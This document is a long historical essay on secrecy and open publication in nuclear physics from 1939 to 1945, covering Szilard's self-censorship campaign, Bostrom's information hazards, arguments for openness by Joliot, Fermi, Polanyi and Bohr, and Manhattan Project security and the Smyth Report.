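The table uses the same invented values for harm and for a wartime bomb. It compares Fermi's 10% chance of a chain reaction with an invented 50% for a more worried physicist. The loss from withholding is 1 unit throughout.

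| Chance that the rival finds the result anyway | Expected harm prevented, at a 10% chance of a chain reaction | Expected harm prevented, at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 (withhold) | 25.0 (withhold) |
| 50% | 2.5 (withhold) | 12.5 (withhold) |
| 90% | 0.5 (publish) | 2.5 (withhold) |
| 98% | 0.1 (publish) | 0.5 (publish) |

Both physicists should withhold a result that a rival is unlikely to find and publish one that a rival is almost certain to find. They disagree only at intermediate probabilities, such as the 90% in this example. The case for secrecy therefore depended on the discovery. Three physicists had thought of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, so hiding the idea alone would have achieved little. Carbon's neutron absorption was a much better candidate for secrecy because it was difficult to measure and a rival could easily get it wrong.

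*r* is hard to estimate, especially when the rival is also withholding results. In April 1940 Szilard had only reports that Germany was working on uranium in secret. When Turner sent him the idea of making plutonium in a reactor that May, Szilard could not have known that German physicists would work it out by July, the date Ord gives. The formula also ignores how long rediscovery takes. A rival who finds a result six months late has still lost six months, and in wartime that delay might be all that the people withholding it hoped to gain.

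### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) developed a general theory of this kind of danger. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes and by the kind of harm that results.

One form is the idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something can be done may also help others do it, which is why Ord counts the feasibility of atomic weapons among the most important secrets of the war. A government had to commit money without knowing how much a bomb would take, and if it spent too little, it would get nothing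 for it. Once it knew that a bomb would work, it could safely spend more. The Soviet Union expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The 1940 carbon measurement is another example.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to a powerful possibility that is already public. The Paris paper of April 1939 was partly an attention hazard. Readers of *Nature* had known for a month that fission released neutrons, but the new estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments. The paper fits Bostrom's definition awkwardly, because the definition covers only true information and the estimate was too high. Still, readers correctly concluded from it that a chain reaction was a serious possibility.

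Published information can also go unnoticed. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite and heavy water as moderators, but the countries that could have used these results apparently overlooked them. Secrecy can itself draw attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, and Ord reports that the Soviets inferred an American bomb project when prominent scientists' names disappeared from the journals.

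Szilard was mainly worried about what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, the risk that information will make an enemy stronger. Bostrom separates this from a development hazard, in which progress in a field creates new dangers whoever the current enemies are, such as nuclear war between later rivals. Szilard's plan addressed only the enemy hazard. He wanted to keep results from Germany while physicists in friendly countries went on working, and in July 1939 he pressed Fermi to work faster. Bostrom notes that people can also respond to a hazard by doing less of the research that produces it. That would have protected the world from an American bomb as well, but it would have left nuclear research to Germany if German physicists carried on.

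Still, Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. He also suggests that the strongest reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard, because scientists who allow convenient exceptions may weaken fragile norms of seeking and reporting the truth. In the formula above, this damage belongs in *V*, so a physicist who counts only the delay to a single paper will underestimate the harm of withholding it.

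### How well Szilard's precautions worked

Szilard is reputed to have foreseen a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its risk. In 2015 Katja Grace examined whether this was true, and whether it held lessons for advanced AI, in a 72-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of such systems. She drew on primary and secondary sources and two interviews. MIRI's *New report* gives her main conclusions but warns that nobody had separately vetted them.

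Grace found that Szilard correctly anticipated the chain reaction, the enormous power of a bomb based on it, and the part such a bomb might play in the war with Germany. His actions were less successful. His patent did not keep nuclear technology secret or interest the military. His and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to the Uranium Committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

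She judged Szilard's efforts to stop publication more successful, since they kept many sensitive results out of print and seem to have encouraged others to do the same. These efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. But they may have made little difference in practice, because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Germany's failure to build a bomb is therefore not evidence that Szilard's secrecy worked, though a precaution can be wise even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

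Joliot's refusal largely ended the attempt at an international agreement, but the following year Szilard helped to keep the carbon measurement and Turner's plutonium paper out of print. MIRI gives too little weight to this later work when it describes the effort as having largely ended with the refusal.

Grace left open whether Szilard meant the patent to hide his idea or to advertise it to the military. In April 2014, Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Wellerstein thought Szilard wanted to attract the British authorities and did not expect a patent to stop the Germans. A 1907 British law allowed inventors to assign weapons patents to the Crown and have them kept secret. Using it ensured that security officials and technical experts would look closely at Szilard's idea, and he hoped they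 would then pay for research.

This would make the patent an early version of what he did in February 1940, when he used an unpublished paper to get the government's attention. It also makes the patent weak evidence that he was already trying in 1934 to keep the subject from Germany. His 1935 letter to Lindemann is much better evidence, because in it he proposed restricting results to physicists in a few countries.

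Wellerstein also thinks there was no good reason in 1934 to believe Szilard's idea would work, since it depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed. This shows a weakness in the policy of assuming the worst. If British physicists had followed it in 1935, they might have kept research on beryllium secret even though it led nowhere. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe and attach a small probability to it, so the policy needs some evidence that the danger is physically possible. The discovery of fission supplied that evidence, and the case for secrecy was far stronger in 1939 than four years earlier.

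### Whether the secrecy would ever end

A critic could object that physicists who followed this rule would never publish anything frightening. In the example, withholding is justified whenever the chance of misuse exceeds 1 in 5,000, and nobody can show that the chance is smaller than that. A greater imagined harm would lower the threshold further.

The best reply is that physicists should repeat the calculation as circumstances change. The loss from withholding a result grows with the delay, and the danger of publishing it may shrink when a war ends or a rival finds the same result. If the chance of misuse in the example fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected harm would drop to half a unit, and physicists should publish the paper.

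Szilard's proposals were also milder than a ban. The plan of 31 March 1939 would have delayed printing while cooperating laboratories kept exchanging manuscripts, so the people best able to use a result could still have checked it and built on it. This exchange, the journals' proof of priority, and the payments he later proposed for young physicists would all have reduced *V*, the loss from waiting. He did not want to withhold everything, and he published his uranium and water experiments that August.

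The plan was much vaguer about when the delay would end. Journals were to hold papers until it was "certain" that no harm would follow. This test was far stricter than weighing harm against benefit, and a dangerous result might never pass it. Szilard and Weisskopf set no date for reviewing the decision. The secrets of the bomb became permanent, though Wellerstein told Grace that the scientists who set up self-censorship expected it to be temporary, and that even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

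## The argument for open publication

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski feared Hitler's moves towards war as much as Szilard did, but they published anyway because they thought a pact of silence would fail. Fermi objected to secrecy because he believed scientists had a duty to publish. Other defenders of openness argued that science goes wrong when critics can't see it. Bohr had gone along with Szilard's plan in 1939, but during the war he came to believe secrecy between governments would lead to a nuclear arms race.

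### Why the French published

As head of the team, Joliot had to answer the telegram of 31 March, but he first discussed it at length with the other two. Weart pieced together their reasons from what they remembered later.

Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. Physicists also relied on this fellowship in their work. In a recording published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kowarski described his team's relationship with Fermi's as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each group quoted the other and used its results. Szilard's plan would have preserved some of this exchange among the cooperating laboratories but shut out colleagues in Germany and the Soviet Union.

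The French also doubted that everyone else would keep silent. As far as they knew, the only people promoting this unprecedented pact were two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Their doubt was reasonable given what they had heard, but by then most of the American and British physicists concerned had agreed to it.

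If others published first, the French would lose the credit and might then struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. The plan in the telegram protected their credit but offered no other funding, and a ministry or company was unlikely to pay for a discovery it had never heard of.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that credit matters so much to scientists because they give up nearly all property rights in their discoveries and receive only recognition in return, which depends on publishing. Scientists therefore have both a personal interest in publishing and a professional duty to publish, so it's hard to tell which one motivates them. This doesn't make the French team's arguments false, but the team had a motive to accept any estimate that favoured publication, including its own estimate of how far off a bomb was.

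The team expected reactors to supply industrial power well before anyone could build a weapon. That judgement held for a bomb made of natural uranium, but not for one made of uranium-235 or plutonium. Power and weapons were also harder to separate than their contrast implied, because the reactors they wanted to develop for power would also produce plutonium.

The bomb came before any important industrial use of nuclear energy. In September 1944, ten months before the first test, Vannevar Bush and Lord Cherwell told Roosevelt that they expected no such use for perhaps ten years. Bush, who directed American wartime research, recorded the conversation in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, was the Frederick Lindemann to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1935.

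The French had another objection, which applied even if everyone kept the pact. They expected copies passing between laboratories in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and they assumed that physicists there already knew a chain reaction mattered. German physicists did know, but they had not yet taken the idea to their government. After the Paris estimate appeared in *Nature*, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Withholding the estimate might have delayed these letters, although it could not have kept the idea from the men who wrote them.

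### Publication as a duty

Fermi objected to secrecy on principle. As Szilard recalled their meeting in March 1939, Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality. Others at Columbia told Pegram that restricting publication would be futile and an undesirable breach of scientific custom. These are separate objections, because if secrecy breaches a duty, a physicist should hesitate even when it would work.

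Fermi held a strong presumption in favour of publishing, but accepted that a serious enough danger could outweigh it. He gave way to the majority in 1939 and to Pegram in 1940. In a 1952 newspaper article, quoted in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008), he wrote that the physicists' silence broke with scientific tradition and "was not taken lightly". He said he was among those who had agreed to it for fear of helping the Nazis. He added that secrecy had seemed an unwelcome necessity during the war and still did.

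How strong the presumption should be depends partly on how open science is in practice. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the scientific norm of communication, and noted that people disapproved even of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty. In *States of Secrecy*, Vermeir and Margócsy (2012) report that historians have since found secrecy throughout scientific practice, from craft guilds to biotechnology companies. They cite a survey in which the share of scientists who felt safe discussing their ongoing work fell from 50% in 1966 to 26% in 1998.

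Physicists in 1939 also kept secrets of this kind. Weart notes that scientists had for centuries held back results until they were ready to publish, so that competitors could not use a hint to reach the next result first. If tradition allowed a physicist to stay silent for a month to beat a rival laboratory, it is hard to argue that it forbade the same silence to hinder Hitler. Szilard's opponents had stronger grounds to object that the delay had no fixed end and that someone other than the author would decide when it was over.

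### Criticism and the correction of error

The British physicist J. D. Bernal and the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi both gave reasons for the presumption of open publication that did not depend on custom. They believed that science depends on open exchange, though they disagreed about most other things. Bernal admired Soviet planning of science, while Polanyi thought any attempt to steer science towards social goals was impossible and "indeed nonsensical".

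In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal wrote that modern science had grown up alongside "a definite rejection of the ideal of secrecy". According to Weart, who cites the book, socially minded scientists of the time commonly believed that interfering with open criticism would pervert science as well as slow it down. When a physicist publishes a wrong measurement, others can repeat it and find the mistake. If only a few people see the measurement, they may miss the mistake and build further work on it.

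Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that a group must finish as fast as possible. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, each will find that few of their pieces fit together. If each works separately with a copy of every piece, the group will do little better than its best member. The helpers work much faster when they all sit around one puzzle, because each can see the latest piece go in and look for the next one that fits. Scientists do the same by reading one another's results. If they were completely isolated, Polanyi argued, they would soon exhaust the problems they already had, and progress would stop.

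Polanyi gave a similar account of how scientists judge one another's work. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields. These areas of competence overlap, and the overlaps form chains that hold distant fields to a common standard. Polanyi was not writing about military secrets, but his account implies that secrecy weakens this scrutiny, because a paper that only a dozen people may read can be criticised only by those dozen.

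This objection is weaker against Szilard's plan than against the government secrecy that followed, because Szilard wanted the leading laboratories to keep reading one another's manuscripts. Secrecy inside a project can do more damage. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books that the early American effort consisted of committees "so secret from one another that they could make little progress".

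The argument from error also gives a country at war a reason for secrecy. Open criticism corrects an enemy's mistakes too, so the more valuable it is, the more the country gains by withholding it. If Fermi and Anderson had published their carbon measurement, German physicists would have had reason to check their own measurement, which wrongly led them to give up on graphite.

Bernal made a further argument in *Science for Peace and Socialism*, which he wrote with the philosopher Maurice Cornforth in the late 1940s. They accepted that purely military research had to be secret, but argued that nobody could confine secrecy to it, since almost any result might one day be useful for weapons. They cited the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt, who pointed out that the size of the earth was a secret because soldiers needed it to aim long-range rockets. They also argued that scientists who feared giving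 something away by accident would stop talking freely, even if their own work was not secret.

Bernal and Cornforth exempted the Soviet Union from this criticism, claiming that war research did not dominate civil science there. But John Manley, who had reviewed papers on weapon design for the Manhattan Project's declassification office, also thought that secrecy had spread. In *Secret Science* (1950), he wrote that considerable parts of biology, chemistry, mathematics, medicine, metallurgy and physics were advancing under secrecy imposed by law.

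### Bohr's open world

Bohr's case for openness concerned war between states more than the health of science. Early in 1943 he refused an invitation to do scientific work in Britain because he did not think anyone could build a bomb during the war. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) recounts how quickly he changed his mind. He escaped from occupied Denmark that September, and a briefing in London on the Allied project convinced him that a bomb might be ready within months. He joined the project and began trying to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it.

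Bohr set out his reasoning in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, which he quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that the American lead would not last. The project was huge but had proved far smaller than he might have expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to make the materials and increase their effects, so other industrial countries would be able to follow. If they prepared in secret, each would have to fear that the others were ahead, and the advantage of having the bomb first might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security".

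Countries could agree not to compete, but each would need to know that the others were keeping their word. Bohr thought this required them to exchange information and open their industry, including military preparations, to one another. He thought inspection was practical because producing nuclear explosives took unusual effort. Governments would make these concessions only in return for a guarantee of common security, and working out that guarantee might build trust.

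In a second memorandum, in March 1945, Bohr argued that the approach also had to come early. He warned that if the Allies waited until their preparations were far advanced, an offer to cooperate might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

In Bostrom's later terms, Szilard had worried about an enemy hazard and Bohr was worrying about a development hazard. Their remedies also differed. Oppenheimer explained that Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about the future and about shared responsibility. This first step did not require anyone to publish a paper or reveal how to build a bomb. Public disclosure would come after the governments had reached an understanding. In the long run, though, Bohr wanted universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise.

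Roosevelt at first sent Bohr encouraging messages through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend. Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, while preparing the Normandy landings. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper" would keep him from making his case. The meeting was a disaster by Aaserud's account, and Churchill spent part of it arguing with Cherwell. Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August, and he promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

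The two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park on 19 September. In their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) (Tube Alloys was the British code name for the bomb project), they rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

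Aaserud traces the suspicion of Bohr to two contacts. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow, and Bohr had declined in a reply he prepared with the British Secret Service. Bohr had also discussed the bomb with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. Oppenheimer suspected that Bohr made things worse after meeting Roosevelt by sending a further note, which suggested that scientists who trusted one another might help prepare the ground.

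Neither leader seems to have rejected Bohr's actual argument. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood it, since Bohr had not proposed telling the world. Bush's account of a White House meeting three days after Hyde Park supports Oppenheimer's view. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb immediately, use it as a threat against Germany and have Britain and America keep the peace by controlling it, which was close to the opposite of Bohr's plan. Bush was not hostile to openness himself, and told Roosevelt that he expected the scientific side to be published freely after the war and hoped the Russians would take part. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written the day after the meeting, he reported that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

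Nobody tried Bohr's plan, so the main question is whether Stalin would have agreed to it. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". He still thought approaching Stalin would have been worthwhile, because it might have freed Americans from their delusions about how well secrecy worked.

Openness would also have required far more disclosure from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In 1950 Bohr acknowledged that it would demand greater changes from countries building new social systems "in temporary seclusion", a tactful reference to the Soviet Union. The Americans offered a form of openness in the Baruch plan of 1946, which their own military delegation said would leave no military secrets. Bernal and Cornforth, who condemned secrecy in science, rejected the plan. They objected that it required inspection while putting off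 any discussion of destroying American bombs until every other condition had been met. They thought this would give the United States control over the military power of the whole world.

Later events give Bohr's argument some support. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, who advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear arms control, with opening parts of the Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programs to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel argues that this helped end the Cold War arms race. If so, openness can build trust between nuclear rivals, as Bohr had hoped. But this openness came four decades later, under a leader who wanted it, when the arms race Bohr had hoped to prevent was already under way.

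### "No secret to be kept"

In the autumn of 1945, while Congress was drafting a law on atomic energy, former Manhattan Project scientists made a simpler case for openness. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept" (Wellerstein 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). They said Soviet scientists could discover the facts of nature as well as Americans could, so secrecy would at best slow them slightly, and it would badly harm American science. The Franck Report, by scientists in the project's Chicago branch, had already warned in June that an American monopoly would last only a few years. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, tried to prove that there was no secret by deducing the bomb's design from published sources.

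The slogan was true of the basic physics, much of which physicists had published by 1940, and Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work, but the slogan was not true of everything the project had learned. The American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Oppenheimer helped to write, counted knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how, as part of the American monopoly and acknowledged that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's work.

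The more careful version of the scientists' argument allowed for this. They agreed that secrecy might gain some time, but thought it would cost more than it was worth. Suppose a rival would need *T* months to build a bomb without secrecy, and secrecy adds *D* months but slows research at home by a share *s*. By the time the rival has a bomb, the home country will have made (*T* + *D*) × (1 − *s*) months of progress, compared with *T* months if it had published. Secrecy leaves it further ahead only if

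*s* < *D* / (*T* + *D*)

To use invented figures, if a rival needs 48 months and secrecy adds 6, secrecy helps if it slows home research by less than about 11%. If secrecy adds 24 months, it helps if the slowdown is less than about 33%. Nobody in 1945 could measure the delay or the slowdown. The scientists assumed the delay would be short and the slowdown large, and like the French team, they had a professional interest in believing this.

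The calculation also assumes that a government mainly wants to stay ahead in research. The scientists were arguing about how to make progress, but many of the people they had to persuade wanted to keep a monopoly on the bomb for as long as possible. A government with that aim would count six extra months as a gain even if its own laboratories did less.

Weart notes that Szilard and Teller, who had pressed for silence in 1939, both later argued strongly for open publication. Szilard also appealed directly to Stalin in a published letter. He would have preferred to send it privately, but could not get permission under the Logan Act, a 1799 law that restricts private citizens' dealings with foreign governments.

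This was consistent with Szilard and Teller's earlier position. In 1939 they had wanted to keep particular results from Germany while war threatened. By the end of 1945, Germany had lost and the bomb was public knowledge.

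## The argument for government secrecy: the Manhattan Project and the law that followed

The argument for leaving secrecy to the state was that physicists had been unable to enforce it themselves. Joliot could refuse Szilard's plan in 1939 because nobody had authority over him. McMillan and Abelson published their neptunium paper in 1940 without having been told it was sensitive. Breit's committee gave American journals a way to identify sensitive papers, but it relied on voluntary cooperation and couldn't control what physicists told friends or reporters. A government could investigate leaks and punish those responsible. It also knew the army's plans, so it could judge how much a disclosure would harm the war effort.

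### From the physicists to the army

Government secrecy began while Breit was still writing to editors. In June 1940 the Uranium Committee became part of the new National Defense Research Committee, which organised military research. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, explains that the new committee adopted the security rules of the army and navy, which required it to classify sensitive material, obtain clearances for all its employees and limit what each of them knew.

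Vannevar Bush, who took over the uranium work in 1941, saw secrecy partly as a way to control people. In February 1942 the navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, a leading fission scientist, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the navy, according to *Documents from Restricted Data*, a selection of papers behind *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy. Newspapers and journals had already speculated a good deal about uranium, so excluding a knowledgeable scientist would not keep him quiet. Bush thought it might be safer to bring such a person in, swear him to secrecy and watch him. If a weapon began to look imminent, he wrote, the government should put "under thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

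On 9 March 1942, Bush reported to Roosevelt that the explosive looked more powerful than he had believed and its production more certain (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). He expected to start building production plants by the following summer and proposed handing the whole matter to the War Department at that point, but did not mention secrecy as a reason. Roosevelt agreed two days later, on condition that the department had made adequate provision for "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). Wellerstein writes that officials came to read those two words as an order for unprecedented secrecy, which covered even the project's existence.

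According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and its allies from learning of Allied interest in atomic weapons, so that Germany would not speed up its own work. They also wanted to keep out spies and saboteurs, and to use the bomb with the greatest possible surprise. Szilard had shared the first aim and could pursue it by keeping certain measurements out of print. Surprise required much more secrecy, because a German agent could notice an enormous factory without understanding the physics.

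Someone also had to decide when secrecy should give way to other needs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, wrote that every security decision depended on finishing the bomb and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Robert Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". He later told the secretary of war that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

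This is the kind of judgement that defenders of state control had in mind. Breit's reviewers could decide whether a paper was dangerous, but they could not weigh a security risk against the needs of a weapons laboratory. Groves was hardly neutral, though, because he wanted the bomb as much as Fermi and Joliot had wanted to publish.

### Keeping the workers ignorant

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Under the project's regulations, this meant that a person could have a piece of information only if they needed it to do their job, and then only as much of it as the job required. Employees were to work in small teams that did not discuss or inspect one another's work.

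The army extended compartmentalization from laboratories to factories and suppliers. Managers divided up blueprints so that no one person could see what a plant was for. Manufacturers had to make the parts of an item in one place and assemble them in another, and plants spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant, officials told workers a plausible but false story about what they were making. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*.

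Groves thought the policy also made people more efficient because it kept them to their own tasks, although Szilard and other scientists blamed it for long delays. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer listed the subjects that the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could discuss with each other and named the people who could discuss them. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

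Los Alamos existed partly because the project's leaders thought universities were too hard to control. Its scientists worked behind a fence in the mountains of New Mexico, and censors read their mail. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes the coloured badges that showed what each person was allowed to know. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical area but were not allowed any classified information. Clerks with blue badges could see names and schedules, and technicians with red badges could know a great deal about their own jobs but nothing else. People with white badges had the widest access, and Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for them. He was looking for a compromise between Groves's rules and the free discussion most of the scientists wanted.

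The project employed so many people that keeping workers ignorant was more useful than having them promise silence. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found from a once-secret personnel report that employment rose from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in the middle of 1944. Turnover was high, so the total number of workers was much larger. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945. The hiring figures may count some people more than once.

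At Hanford in Washington State, where the project built its plutonium reactors, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month. The army could not keep watch on everyone who left, but most of them knew little that they could reveal. Los Alamos, where the scientists did know the project's purpose, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

### Patents, newspapers and leaks

Patent applications could also reveal secrets, because patents normally make an invention public in return for exclusive rights. Joliot and Halban had applied for American patents on their uranium work, and on 7 March 1942 Bush wrote to the commissioner of patents, Conway Coe, asking to discuss them (Wellerstein 2012, *70 years ago*). The applications repeatedly mentioned that fission could cause catastrophic explosions, which *Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog* describes as encouragement to anyone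 thinking about bombs. Bush also did not want foreigners to control atomic energy, so he had both security and commercial reasons for secrecy.

The press was harder to control because the government had no power to censor it. During the war, newspapers and broadcasters followed a voluntary code from the Office of Censorship. The Espionage Act of 1917 let the government prosecute a soldier or scientist who leaked defence secrets. But Wellerstein explains that officials almost never prosecuted newspapers for printing them, because the Constitution protects the press and a trial would draw attention to the secret.

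In February 1943 Bush proposed adding atomic energy to the code. Groves and the army's intelligence chief feared this might do more harm than good, since every editor who read a list of forbidden subjects would learn what the government was hiding. They agreed after a former newspaper editor at the Office of Censorship insisted there was no other way to keep the project out of the press. On 28 June the office asked editors and broadcasters to avoid mentioning atomic energy, "atom smashing", heavy water, cyclotrons and certain elements, including uranium and plutonium.

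Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) excerpts Groves's memoirs, in which he gave three principles for controlling publication. Nothing published should disclose vital information, and nothing should draw attention to any part of the project. It was especially important to keep such material away from enemy agents and from readers who knew enough science to guess the rest. Complete silence could also draw attention. When the army was moving people off their land at Hanford and some of them went to court, censorship officials persuaded Groves to let local papers cover it, because residents would have noticed if the papers had said nothing.

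Wellerstein judges that the worst press leak came in March 1944. John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos, directed by Oppenheimer, after a holiday in New Mexico. He repeated a rumour that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop aircraft engines. But a spy could have learned a good deal from the article, which named a leading theoretical physicist, gave the location and reported explosions. The Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from following up the story. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Editors had agreed to the censorship code voluntarily, but a general could still find other ways to punish a journalist who broke it.

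Groves's security force had eleven branch offices, from New York to Pasadena. Its agents watched suspects while posing as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. They handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information to unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the official Manhattan District History, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 investigators looked into Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

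If about half a million people worked on the project, 1,500 leaks is three per thousand people. That counts only the leaks investigators found, and they missed the worst ones. Officials believed in 1944 that they had prevented any substantial espionage, but *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) notes that they were mistaken. The project was also less well hidden at home than the army later claimed. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that shortly before Hiroshima, politicians and journalists in Washington treated the army's work on an atomic weapon as an open secret.

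When an employee had talked, security officers usually reprimanded them, reminded them of the Espionage Act and warned them. The official history credits most of the project's secrecy to patriotism, loyalty to the soldiers and a belief that publicity would help the enemy. Physicists had withheld papers in 1940 for much the same reasons. The army's main advantages over Breit's committee were its reach and its ability to investigate. It needed the threat of prison less than one would expect from the argument for state control.

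### Which part of the state decided

In his March 1942 letter, Bush told Roosevelt that questions of general policy were limited to five people: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, James Conant of Harvard, and Bush himself. Groves also applied his need-to-know rule to members of Congress, and for two years the project used money that Congress had voted for the army's engineers.

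By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to hide in that way. Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed three House leaders in February, and senior senators heard the same in June. The leaders promised to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. Wellerstein points out that the project's managers had a particular reason to fear Congress, because it could have cut off the money, whereas Germany probably could not have stopped the American bomb by learning about it.

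Representative Albert Engel of Michigan challenged the arrangement in February 1945. He had heard that scientists had persuaded Roosevelt to back "breaking down the atom", and he threatened to oppose the budget and make the rumours public. Stimson refused to tell him more, but with a colleague's help persuaded him to drop the threat in return for a visit. In May, when the project had already spent most of its money, Engel toured the Tennessee plants with four other congressmen, who went home satisfied.

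An elected government has a better claim than a few physicists to decide what the public may know, but that claim is weaker when most elected representatives do not know there is a decision to make.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its own account of how the project had made the bomb. Groves supported publication because he thought it would help him keep the remaining secrets. Smyth, who wrote the report, recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that a detailed report had been favoured both by people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and by those who wanted to reveal as little as possible. The second group reasoned that too many people had worked on the project, and its discoveries were too spectacular, for all of it to stay secret. They thought an official account would set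 a limit on disclosure that the government could then enforce.

Smyth began in March 1944 by writing a full draft, without knowing whether the government would ever publish it. Officials then drew up rules for what could stay, and the physicist Richard Tolman checked the text against them paragraph by paragraph. Four days before Hiroshima, Stimson and his advisers were still arguing with British officials, whose consent to publication they needed under a wartime agreement. Stimson called publication the "lesser evil", in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008). He hoped a careful statement with nothing vital in it would "take the stage away from the others". President Truman made the final decision after the bombing of Nagasaki.

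The published version of the Smyth Report contained basic nuclear physics and a good deal of administrative history. Officials removed weapon design, plutonium metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, counts just two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Smyth later gave two examples of major secrets the report left out: the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge, and an effect that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working.

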